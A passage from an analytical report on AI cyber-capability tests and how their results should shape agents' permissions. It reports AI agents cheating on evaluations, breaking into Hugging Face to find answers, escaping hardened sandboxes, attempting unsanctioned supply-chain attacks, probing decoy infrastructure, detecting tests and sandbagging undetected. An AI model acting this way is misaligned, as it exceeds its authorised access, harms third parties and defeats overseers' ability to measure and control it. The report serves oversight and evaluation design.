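Without a planted route, nobody could be sure beforehand that the task was possible. If all three models had failed, AISI could not have known whether the network was secure or the models were weak attackers. The Astra results show that the task was possible, which makes GPT-5.6 Sol's failures more informative, although AISI says it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. AISI also reports that the Astra models did "original and experimental security research", forming and testing hypotheses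 and building their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before.

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for an intruder, so the runs don't show whether either model could avoid detection or keep its access after someone noticed. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted 15 hours, long enough for an alert team to respond, though many companies have no such team on duty at night. AISI had found the same gap in The Last Ones, which also did not penalise actions that would set off an alert. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that tests include active defenders, partly because models may soon solve every range that lacks them.

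Some evidence suggests that defenders would make a difference. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security testing company Irregular reports results from a set of short tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at attacking simulated networks and at finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% of the time at evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The set has only 22 tasks across those three areas, so the comparison is rough. Still, evasion was the skill that hardly improved, and it is the one that a range without defenders tests least.

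A configuration error also gave the models more access to the company's internal systems than AISI intended, though it gave them no passwords. In effect, they started as an intruder who was already inside the network, so the results probably overstate how easily they could break in from outside.

A working agent starts inside, so for an operator deciding on its permissions, the mistaken version of Zero Energy may well be closer to the real situation than the intended one. A company's own agent usually also holds some credentials, which the tested models did not. But an agent that can reach only one folder starts with less access than those models had. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

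The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users. Thesis9 points out that this leaves an attacker with fewer ways in but also less to search through. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", which is right for the network it built, but an agent could do worse on a larger network that somebody is defending.

### Flaws in real software

A range tests whether an agent can get through a network that testers designed. Irregular's FrontierCyber instead gives a model current, off-the-shelf software or hardware with no planted flaws, and sets a goal that a script can verify, such as running its own code. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular ran these tests in cooperation with OpenAI.

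| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are not very reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. So an operator should not assume that a model can't harm a system just because testers have rated similar systems hard.

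Two of the flaws that GPT-6 Astra found are directly relevant to permissions. On an up-to-date mobile device, it found that an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them. In a widely used open-source database, it found a flaw that lets anyone with network access to the server run commands there with the database program's own privileges. In the invoice example, the stronger agent had to go through the package server and the build machine to alter the order database. If the order database ran on this software, an agent as skilled as GPT-6 Astra could probably reach it in one step.

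In a third finding, the model ran its own code inside a common browser, but Irregular had disabled the browser's sandbox for the test. An attacker would need a second flaw to take over an ordinary copy of the browser.

Irregular concludes that the abilities it saw did not extend to fully hardened targets. This can be consistent with the result on Zero Energy, which AISI calls hardened, because a network of well-made programs can still have a weak connection between two of them. An intruder on a network can use the first weakness it finds, rather than having to find a flaw in a particular target, as an elite challenge requires.

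### Errors that make a score too low

The elicitation gap is the difference between the capability a test brought out and the most that anyone could bring out. Nobody can observe that maximum, so evaluators can only compare the results of weaker and stronger elicitation. The difference between those results is the minimum that the weaker effort missed.

Small token budgets are the best-documented cause of underestimated capability. In early 2026, AISI and Irregular found that evaluators need large budgets to understand recent models' cyber capabilities. Later that year, AISI reported that raising the usual caps changed the capability it measured, the difficulty of the tasks agents could solve and how fast the best models appeared to improve. The apparent rate of improvement would change if newer models make better use of long runs, because much of their advantage would not show up under a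 low cap.

In Zero Energy, at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs lasted 42.6 hours or more. If AISI had stopped every run after a day, at least six of the eleven successes would have counted as failures, and the same model's perfect score would have fallen to 45% or less.

Allowing only one attempt instead of several has a similar effect. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average but solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. If an agent will run every day, the second figure is often the better guide to what it could do.

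Weak tools also lower scores. A model that can read a program's code but has no way to run it may fail for reasons unrelated to its skill. The Astra models repaired and built tools during the Zero Energy runs, so a poor toolkit may matter less for models like them than for earlier ones, although repairing or building tools would still use up part of their budget.

Broken or impossible tasks count as failures however capable the model is. ExploitGym may contain many of these, since every model OpenAI tested had failed the same 22% of its tasks. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's score on ExploitGym as 42.4%. If all of those tasks are impossible and the score covers the full set, the highest possible score is 78%, and GPT-6 Astra solved about 54% of the possible tasks. Testers often can't tell an impossible task from a very hard one, but a single success without cheating proves that a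 task is possible.

Models may also deliberately underperform, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could do so undetected when researchers told it to.

### Errors that make a score too high

A model can score well on a test by remembering or finding the answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of exploiting software flaws. OpenAI then ran it on a version of the test rebuilt from flaws discovered in the previous three months, and the score fell to 39.0%. Leaked answers probably explain some of that fall, since the model may have read about the older flaws during training, but the newer flaws may also be harder. The lower score is more relevant to an operator whose software is fully patched, while the higher one matters to an operator who is slow to install patches, because an attacker can also use what it remembers about published flaws.

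Agents can also get the answer in ways the testers did not intend, such as by reading the scoring program. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating raises the score for the assigned skill, and an automatic scorer may not detect it, so people have to read the record of what the agent did. AISI has released a tool, Transect, to help them follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

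Cheating can require skill. An agent that broke into Hugging Face to find answers should get no credit for the ExploitGym task, but the break-in showed more about what the agent could do than many of the tasks could have. Testers who only delete such runs lose useful evidence.

Leftovers from earlier runs are a related problem. RAND observed one model saving time and money by using progress that a different model had already made against the same target, much as some of AISI's agents did in July. If testers want to know what one agent can do alone, they have to restore the environment before each run. But an operator with hundreds of agents on one network should also want a test that lets them build on one another's work.

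A model that suspects it is being tested could score lower or higher as a result. It may refuse or make less effort, or it may attack more freely because it believes the targets are imaginary, as Anthropic's models appeared to do in the incidents last summer. Hiding a test from a capable agent is difficult. In April 2026, AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent named the institute, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

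These errors do not reliably cancel out. A test with a small budget and leaked answers may produce a plausible score that does not reflect what the agent can do.

### Testing ability and inclination separately

In a capability test, testers tell the model to attack, so the result cannot show how often it would attack when asked to do something else. To measure that propensity, testers give the model an ordinary or limited task in a setting where a harmful shortcut is available, and count how often it takes the shortcut. They should keep the safeguards and instructions that the model will have in use, because removing these changes the behaviour being measured. Estimating a propensity takes many runs, although one success can be enough to prove a capability.

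OpenAI's assessments suggest that GPT-6 Astra is more able to do harm than GPT-5.6 Sol but less inclined to, which shows why an operator needs to measure both ability and inclination. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra's cyber capability as Critical, the highest level in the company's safety framework, and in the same announcement described the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks, monitors flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

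AISI found the opposite about GPT-6 Astra's inclination in one important case. On 28 September, it reported that the model attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install.

Both findings can be correct. A model may behave better in everyday programming and worse in the particular situations that AISI simulated. It is also possible that a more capable model gets more opportunities to misbehave. In a simplified form,

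rate of harmful acts = chance of finding a harmful route × chance of taking it once found.

Suppose an older model finds such a route in 10% of runs and takes it in half of those, so it does harm in 5% of runs. A newer model finds a route in 60% of runs and takes it in a fifth of those, so it does harm in 12%. The newer model is less likely to take a route it finds, but it does harm more than twice as often. These numbers are invented, and AISI's result may have another cause, but a single harm rate can't show whether a model finds more routes or is more likely to take them.

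Propensity also depends heavily on the instructions and software used with the model. On ExploitGym, the production instructions and software could cut attempts by OpenAI's models to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, without changing what the models were able to do. An operator who replaces the standard instructions or connects the model to different software may lose some of that reduction and should measure the rate of attempts again.

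Even a large reduction in attacks may not be enough. If an agent attacked its surroundings in one run out of ten, cutting that rate a hundredfold would still leave one attack in every thousand runs. A company that ran 5,000 such tasks a day could expect about five attacks daily. Most companies don't give their agents tasks like those in ExploitGym, so their starting rate is probably far lower, but they would have to test their own tasks to find out.

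### Permissions for the test itself

The most direct way to learn what an agent could do with some access is to give it that access. This also creates the danger the test was meant to assess, as AISI's open internet access did last summer.

After that incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the three changes AISI made before resuming most of its work in October. It tightened control of internet access, began monitoring evaluations in real time, and reassessed the design of the evaluations and their environments. The July incident had exposed the lack of real-time monitoring.

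OpenAI went further towards isolation. In August, it announced a two-week pause in training while it hardened its research environments. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes offline training and evaluation environments with several layers of defence. The company then had its strongest models attack the boundaries of these environments, using a large amount of computation. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

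OpenAI's exercise was a particularly useful capability test because it targeted the barrier the company actually relied on. An operator who has only a score from somebody else's test range must guess how that network compares with their own. OpenAI's agents found specific holes that engineers could close. As with Anderson's hired intruders, a later round that found nothing would prove much less.

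Other tests are less drastic. AISI's SandboxEscapeBench is designed to measure safely whether agents can break out of containers. AISI has also used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes on its own research platform. A similar search might have caught Anthropic's open connection last summer.

### What tighter access does to the scores

An agent without internet access can't download a missing tool, read an online manual or look up a recently published flaw, so its score may understate what a real attacker could achieve with the same model. But it also can't download the answers, which would inflate its score. If the score drops when testers cut the connection, they can't tell from the drop alone how much of it is due to reduced ability rather than less cheating.

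An offline copy of common packages and documentation would preserve much of the legitimate help that internet access provides. Testers could also record every failed request and check whether the agent was looking for an ordinary tool or for a solution to the exercise. This takes little effort and shows how often the restriction blocked legitimate work. An artificial internet may make the test easier to recognise, which matters more when testers are measuring propensity.

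Internet access was off throughout the Zero Energy runs, and the Astra models still succeeded every time, so they didn't need it for that network. The perfect scores don't measure whether a connection would have made them faster or cheaper, and GPT-5.6 Sol might have done better with one. Comparing scores from before and after the changes is also risky, because the agents' access changed along with the models.

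Safer testing can also delay the results. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, during AISI's pause, and the Zero Energy results for that model appeared almost three months later, though the pause may not have been the only cause of the delay. An operator who adopted the model in September had to set its permissions without those results.

### A test built from the agent's own permissions

Published tests seldom match the access an operator intends to grant. The invoice company could build a closer test from copies of its own systems, with invented suppliers, false orders and a payment list that sends no money. The copy of the package server should run the same software as the real one, and the copy of the build machine should hold a password that works only inside the test.

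In the first set of runs, the testers would tell the agent to divert a payment to a given account. They would switch off its safeguards where the developer allows this, let it run for days, and count a success only if the money would have left the real company. If the agent succeeded, the testers would learn which column of the earlier table applies, which barrier failed, and whether the bank's daily limit would have contained the loss.

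In the second set, the agent would get its normal instructions and safeguards, and a stack of invoices to process. Some runs should contain an obstacle, such as an order missing from the database or a package that won't install, because agents in several experiments and incidents described earlier went beyond their task when something they needed was unavailable. The testers would count how often the agent probed the package server, altered an order or used a password it happened to find.

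The copy has to be better isolated than the system it imitates. An agent that can take over the real package server can probably take over its copy, and the testers tell it to try in the first set of runs. They should therefore place the whole copy behind a separate barrier that doesn't depend on the package server, and confirm before starting that nothing inside can reach the internet or the company's real network. The two servers run the same software, so somebody could immediately use any flaw the agent finds in the copy against the company.

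## Whether capability results should set access directly

A capability result can inform two decisions: which files, networks and accounts an agent running on the model is allowed to affect, and who may use the model and with which safeguards switched off. Operators make the first decision for their own agents, and developers make the second. A developer whose staff work with its models has to make both.

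The same capability result can justify tightening the limits on what an agent can reach and loosening the limits on what the model will do. Anthropic's generally available models block most hacking work. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), security professionals who qualify for one of three tiers can use the company's most capable models with fewer blocks. A security firm in one of those tiers has an agent that is more likely to carry out an attack, so the firm has more reason than an ordinary customer to limit what the agent can reach, and it still has to work out those limits itself.

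### Three designs for one company

Suppose the invoice company runs two agents on the same model. One processes invoices with the permissions described earlier. The other maintains the company's software and has command-line access to a server that also holds customer records. When the company chose the model, no tester had seen it complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. A tester then repeats the exercise with a larger token budget, and the model takes over the network in two of ten attempts. One full takeover meets the cyber threshold in the company's policy. The model has not changed, but the company now knows that it can take over the simulated network.

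Under an automatic link, software reads the published score and withdraws certain permissions from every agent that runs on the model. These might include using the command line, downloading packages and doing anything that leads to a payment. The change takes minutes, even on a Saturday night. By Monday the clerk has a backlog of invoices, and nobody has yet noticed that the build machine holds a password a skilled agent could use to alter the order database. If someone later restores the permissions, a skilled agent could still use that password.

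If the score triggers a human decision instead, a named person has to act on it within, say, two working days. That person can redraw the reach graph for a stronger agent, notice the build machine and have it accept only signed packages, while the invoice agent keeps working. The maintenance agent might lose its command line until the company has moved the customer records to another server. This is better than a blanket withdrawal, but both agents keep their old permissions until the person acts. That person may delay because they are on holiday or reluctant to tell the finance director that the invoices will be late.

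The company could also set access by the value of what an agent might damage, whatever the model's score. Before choosing a model, it would ask the bank to cap payments at £20,000 a day and would keep customer records off any server where an agent has a command line. The new score would then not change the agent's access, but weaker models would be under limits they may not need.

AISI moved some way towards this design after the July incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) mentions that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, so the safety of outsiders depends less on judging each new model correctly.

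The company can't easily ignore the score, though, because whether an agent can reach the customer records depends on which barriers it can break. To disregard scores, the company would have to assume that an agent could break any software barrier on the company's own network, and rely on limits that would hold anyway, such as the bank's. For many jobs, that assumption would rule out useful access.

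### The restrictions on Astra

OpenAI's handling of Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, is the best-documented case of a capability result changing access. The company's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels for cyber capability, High and Critical. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems and write working attacks on them. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

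On 7 August 2026 OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, which announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests and assessments by experts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model.

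OpenAI restricted Astra anyway. It began moving work with the model into isolated environments with limited network and tool access, and paused any internal activity that did not yet meet the new requirements. Monitors read the model's written reasoning in every agentic use, including training, and could alert staff to interrupt risky activity. The company also strengthened encryption and other protections for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. These protections guard against theft but do little to limit what an agent can access.

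OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that the two-week pause after the Hugging Face incident covered some of Astra's own training. OpenAI held back larger training runs for future Astra versions longer, and restarted one of them on 28 August once new safety and security requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September.

Expert-led tests had by then produced stronger evidence. Astra built a chain of attacks that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to get from an ordinary account to full control. OpenAI designated the model Critical on 1 September, the first time it had used that level.

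OpenAI released Astra to the public two days later. Astra had reached the framework's highest level, but the framework allows release at that level if the company judges its safeguards sufficient. Ordinary users got a version that refused more hacking requests, and accounts that OpenAI considered higher risk got one that refused still more. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cyber work. OpenAI planned to give defenders access later through Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defensive security work.

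The August statement shows that OpenAI acted on a possibility. Had it waited for the formal designation, Astra would have run under the old controls for another 25 days. People chose the restrictions after reviewing the tests and deciding that they could not rule out the worst case, so the scores did not change the controls automatically.

OpenAI also added what it calls a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which Astra had to pass before OpenAI's staff could use it. Access therefore depended on the model's propensities as well as its capabilities.

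OpenAI describes the internal restrictions too generally for anyone else to check them. "Restricted network and tool access" could mean that an Astra agent had three approved tools or three hundred, and readers cannot tell whether an agent repairing a web page could also reach the package service. The isolation was also imperfect, since OpenAI reported in October that its strongest models had found ways out of hardened virtual machines.

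### What developers' frameworks specify

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have policies similar to OpenAI's, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyber thresholds in all three. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 has one cyber threshold, which applies when a model gives enough help with high-impact cyber attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", relative to a world without generative AI. OpenAI's levels depend on what the model can do, regardless of who uses it. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, for instance if its likely users would do little additional harm with it.

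The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that Anterola and colleagues examined has no cyber threshold. An earlier version named cyber attacks as a possible serious risk but left the threshold undecided, and version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category. Anthropic lists version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as current. According to the contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the thresholds that changed since the previous report concern automated AI research and biological and chemical weapons, so a cyber threshold seems not to have returned.

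Anthropic restricted a model apparently without having a written threshold for doing so. Johnson (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, that the company had put off releasing its newest model and limited employees' use of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that without better safeguards the model was more likely to help criminals or to take unauthorised actions such as hacking. The company could extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. OpenAI, which has a written threshold, took much the same steps. A threshold mainly helps outsiders predict such a decision and check it afterwards.

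None of the three thresholds specifies which permissions an agent should have. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns help to attackers, so it is mostly relevant to who may use a model. OpenAI's Critical level requires stronger safeguards during development, but the August announcement describes the limits on networks and tools as steps the company chose to take. Anthropic's risk report comes closest to discussing permissions, with sections on a review before internal deployment and on sandboxing in training, tests and internal use. These sections are useful descriptions of the company's current practice, but they are weaker than a rule that ties a given score to a given permission.

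*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a related charge by AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is a fair reason to leave out a list of tools, which would soon be out of date, but it does not explain why a framework could not require the company to write one for each model.

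The neglect of permissions may come from how people think about these frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It divides the measures a framework should contain into security against theft or escape of the model, safeguards against misuse, and positive evidence of safety. An agent that has neither escaped nor been stolen, and serves an honest user, but has far too many permissions does not fit neatly into any of these categories.

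### Arguments for a direct link

People can be slow to act on a warning. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a hacking test could continue after an alert, and AISI did not promptly revisit its judgement about internet access as models improved. Software can apply a rule without waiting for people to meet. However, the decision is often the quickest part of the process. OpenAI went from its first strong results on Astra to new restrictions in days, whereas AISI's Zero Energy results for the same model came out almost three months after its release. An automatic rule would have saved little of that time. Such a rule helps most when nobody has the job of reading the results.

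A fixed rule is also more consistent. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and that it is often unclear who has the final say. An automatic rule would let customers predict what will happen after a high score, which these policies do not, and tell afterwards whether the company had followed it.

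But equal scores justify equal treatment only if the models were tested under the same conditions. On The Last Ones, models did up to 59% better when testers raised the token budget from 10 million to 100 million, so two companies with the same rule could treat the same model differently if they read reports that used different budgets. The rule would also set the same restrictions at a company whose build machine holds a password and at one that has removed the password.

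Commercial pressure is a better reason for tying access directly to capability results. Restricting a model costs money immediately, while the benefit is avoiding an accident that may never have happened anyway. The person who has to argue for the restriction also often works for the people who will pay for it. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for the involvement of internal auditors, and only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail. With an automatic rule, employees would not have to argue for the restriction themselves.

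Anthropic's delay in November shows that managers sometimes accept such costs without a rule. A rule also gives limited protection, because a company under pressure can rewrite it. Calvin accuses Anthropic of doing this in version 3 of its policy, which dropped commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not show that risks were under control. Amodei again cites the need for flexibility. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments in 2025 versions had weakened over time without clear justification. An operator who adopts an automatic rule should therefore decide who may change it, preferably someone who does not depend on the agent's output.

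### What a cyber score leaves out

A cyber score doesn't measure many of the ways an agent can do damage. The invoice agent, for example, could quote one supplier's prices to another without any hacking skill. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already identified, so the available tests probably reflect the dangers that people thought of first. These gaps are a very good reason not to widen an agent's access because of a low score, but a much weaker reason not to narrow it after a high one, since all the other limits stay in place.

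Capability also differs from propensity, so a rule that considers only capability can put tighter limits on the better-behaved model. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test during which its agents attacked Hugging Face, and added decoy targets in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to get into the decoys in 56% of tests that simulated the original conditions. Astra is the more capable hacker but never tried, so an automatic rule based on cyber capability would have restricted it more tightly.

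By contrast, Astra did worse than OpenAI's earlier models in AISI's simulations of supply-chain attacks. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) suggests being cautious about good results on alignment tests in general, because training may only have taught the models to do well on such tests. OpenAI had trained Astra with special attention to staying within its authorised scope, and designed the decoys around an incident that OpenAI understood well. Astra may have learned to respect limits everywhere, or mainly in situations like that incident.

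Good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real work. An operator can therefore reasonably base access on what the agent is able to do where a single failure would be intolerable, and use evidence of how it tends to behave for smaller matters, such as how often a person checks its work.

### Disputed thresholds and weak tests

Even with good tests, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's definition of Critical requires attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". The company's published evidence for Astra consisted mainly of benchmark scores and successful attacks on one browser and one operating system. Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. These findings need not conflict if the two companies tested different targets and meant different things by "hardened". But software that sets access based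 on the "Critical" label cannot determine whether the model has crossed the threshold.

A similar uncertainty affects Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. People making the decision can take precautions without settling the question, as OpenAI did in August, but an automatic rule needs a trigger that nobody can dispute, such as a full takeover of a specified network.

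If a high score costs a developer money, it has a reason not to look very hard for one. It can get a low score without dishonesty by ending the test early. OpenAI's announcement about Astra is some evidence against this worry, because OpenAI published an unwelcome result before it had to. But a frightening level of skill is also good advertising, and a company might be less forthcoming about results that only make its model look unreliable.

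Outside testers reduce the problem but usually depend on the developer for access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data, and METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers cannot check how the conclusions follow from the evidence. An operator that tests a model on a copy of its own network can see all the results, and it has a stronger motive to find flaws because it would bear the loss.

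### The cost to defenders

Restrictions also obstruct people trying to fix security flaws. OpenAI warned that its safeguards on Astra might interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to hacking. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the user may be able to review the action and continue. For customers using the API, the task stops. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* points out that agencies and businesses lose some help fixing flaws just as AI makes attacks more common.

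Special access for approved defenders, as in Daybreak Blue or Anthropic's tiers, is a partial answer because it works better for large security firms than for a small company whose only technician has never heard of the programme.

Much of this burden comes from limiting who may use the model. Limiting what it can reach can burden defenders less. A security team can give a fully capable model an isolated copy of the company's network, let it attack anything there, and move the findings out by hand. The copy is less useful during a real break-in, because the model then has to work on the affected machines. Somebody has to decide quickly whether the intruder is more dangerous than the model.

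### A common threshold from expected harm

Anterola and colleagues want thresholds that outsiders can compare and audit, and for misuse they start from expected harm. For each kind of attack,

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success.

They calculate this with and without AI and add up the differences. They then multiply the total by a factor for how widely the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's service. It is lower if the developer vets users, and can be higher if anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards.

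The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Under the central assumptions, a developer that wants to keep the added harm from a model like Claude Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would bring. This implies that public access would add roughly $67 billion of harm a year. If cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, the exposure limit rises to about 7.5%.

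These figures are illustrations. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs themselves, including the effect of vetting users, and the $1 billion figure comes from a California law about single incidents rather than yearly totals. They also write that their threshold should inform decisions about safeguards but should not be the only basis for release decisions.

The proposed trigger does not depend on the dollar figures. A model crosses the lowest threshold if it can complete The Last Ones with 100 million tokens and a fixed set of tools, in a number of attempts that the testers choose beforehand. To avoid relying on one lucky run, the proposal requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, but a single completion is enough to meet this requirement. With the specified method, Clopper–Pearson, the lower end is zero only if every attempt fails.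 For one success in ten attempts, it is about 0.25%.

That is still a sensible trigger, but a capable model can fail to trigger it by chance. A model that completes the range 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60) and staying below the threshold.

Software could apply this trigger without any argument about words like "severe" or "hardened". But Mythos Preview had met it by April 2026, so the trigger can distinguish leading models from older or smaller ones but not from one another. The proposal's higher levels, for finding unknown flaws and for attacking hardened targets, are much harder to define precisely.

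An operator can use the same formula for its own agents. Suppose the invoice agent runs once a day on 250 working days a year, has a 1 in 10,000 chance per run of diverting payments, and could take £20,000 before the bank's limit stopped it. The expected loss is 250 × 0.0001 × £20,000 = £500 a year. If the company sees a new cyber score and decides the chance is ten times higher, the expected loss rises to £5,000. The company could bring it back to £500 by lowering the bank's limit to £2,000 a day.

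In this calculation the score affects only the chance of success and the payment limit affects the harm, so the company can respond to a worrying score by lowering the payment limit, without taking away the agent's tools. But an average is a poor guide where a single event, such as the loss of all customer records, could ruin the company. The operator should then look at the worst case first.

### What METR's review can support

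Anthropic assesses risk by combining capability results with evidence about alignment and safeguards. In its August report, the company argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and sandboxing would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the problems it expects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed this argument for METR in October.

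Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

A finding of low risk that depends on limited capability holds only while capability stays limited. If an operator gives agents wide access because of such a finding in a report like this one, a much higher score for the next model removes most of the reason for that access, even if nothing else in the report has changed. This supports linking capability results directly to tighter access. It does not equally support loosening access, because METR was not persuaded that the other protections would be enough on their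 own.

Measuring the limit is also difficult. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested the model, one of those covered in the August report, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on its abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgement partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. An operator who needs to know that an agent cannot do something will often have only a judgement like this to rely on.

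Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publishing. The reviewers came to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples missing from the public version. Operators have only the public version, so they should be more cautious than its wording implies.

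### Tightening automatically, loosening after review

The arguments so far suggest an asymmetric rule, in which a high score tightens access automatically but a low score loosens it only after a review, mainly because a success is much stronger evidence about a model's abilities than a failure. Progent already applies this kind of rule to changes in an agent's policy. OpenAI came close to the same rule with Astra, although people made the decision both times.

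Automatic tightening can still be a mistake when it is expensive and the possible loss is small. Suppose that suspending the invoice agent for a two-day review costs £2,000 in staff time. With the bank's limit in force, the agent could divert at most £40,000 in those two days, so the suspension is worthwhile on average only if the chance of a theft is above 5%. A high cyber score alone is hardly enough reason to think the chance is that high. With the maintenance agent, losing the customer records might cost £5 million, so a £2,000 suspension would be worthwhile if the chance of losing them were above 0.04%.

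The rule should therefore apply to particular permissions, chosen by the value of the assets they give access to, rather than to every agent that runs on a model. In this example, software would automatically withdraw command-line access to the server that holds customer records as soon as the score arrived. The invoice agent would keep working while a person examined its route to the build machine.

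If a rule can only tighten access, mistaken restrictions become permanent unless someone is responsible for reviewing them. Testers will occasionally count a success that came from cheating or a leaked answer, and after a few such errors, staff will probably look for ways round the rule, such as by giving the agent their own passwords. Each automatic restriction should therefore have a named reviewer and a review date. If the date passes without a decision, the restriction should stay and the case should go to someone more senior.

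The asymmetry also discourages testing. If high scores tighten access and missing scores leave it unchanged, an operator can keep wide permissions by never running the test or by adopting each new model before anyone publishes results. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults suggests starting an untested model with the permissions it would have after a high score.

A reviewer asked to loosen access will often be given a new, lower capability score as the reason. This is weak evidence, especially if the developer has trained the model to refuse more hacking requests. A change to the agent's surroundings is a better reason. If the build machine now accepts only signed packages and the customer records have moved to another server, the agent can reach less than before, even if it is as skilled as its highest score suggests. The reviewer can check both changes directly, without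 having to judge whether a test result is reliable.

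## How uncertainty in capability tests should tighten access

An operator who starts an untested model with narrow permissions has to decide how far to widen them after a good test result. The answer depends on how wrong the result could be. Sampling error arises because testers see only a limited number of runs, and it shrinks as they add more. Elicitation error arises when a test fails to bring out everything the model can do, and repeating the same test does not reduce it.

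### What a clean test rules out

Suppose testers run an agent n times, independently, and it never misuses its access. If the true chance of misuse in each run is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that would give a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Ten runs without misuse give an upper limit of about 26% on the misuse rate, and 59 give 5%. For larger tests without misuse, the limit is close to 3/n, where n is the number of runs. A more general formula covers tests in which some misuse occurred. For example, one misuse in ten runs raises the limit from 26% to 39%. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proves that the limit from this formula falls below the true rate at most 5% of the time.

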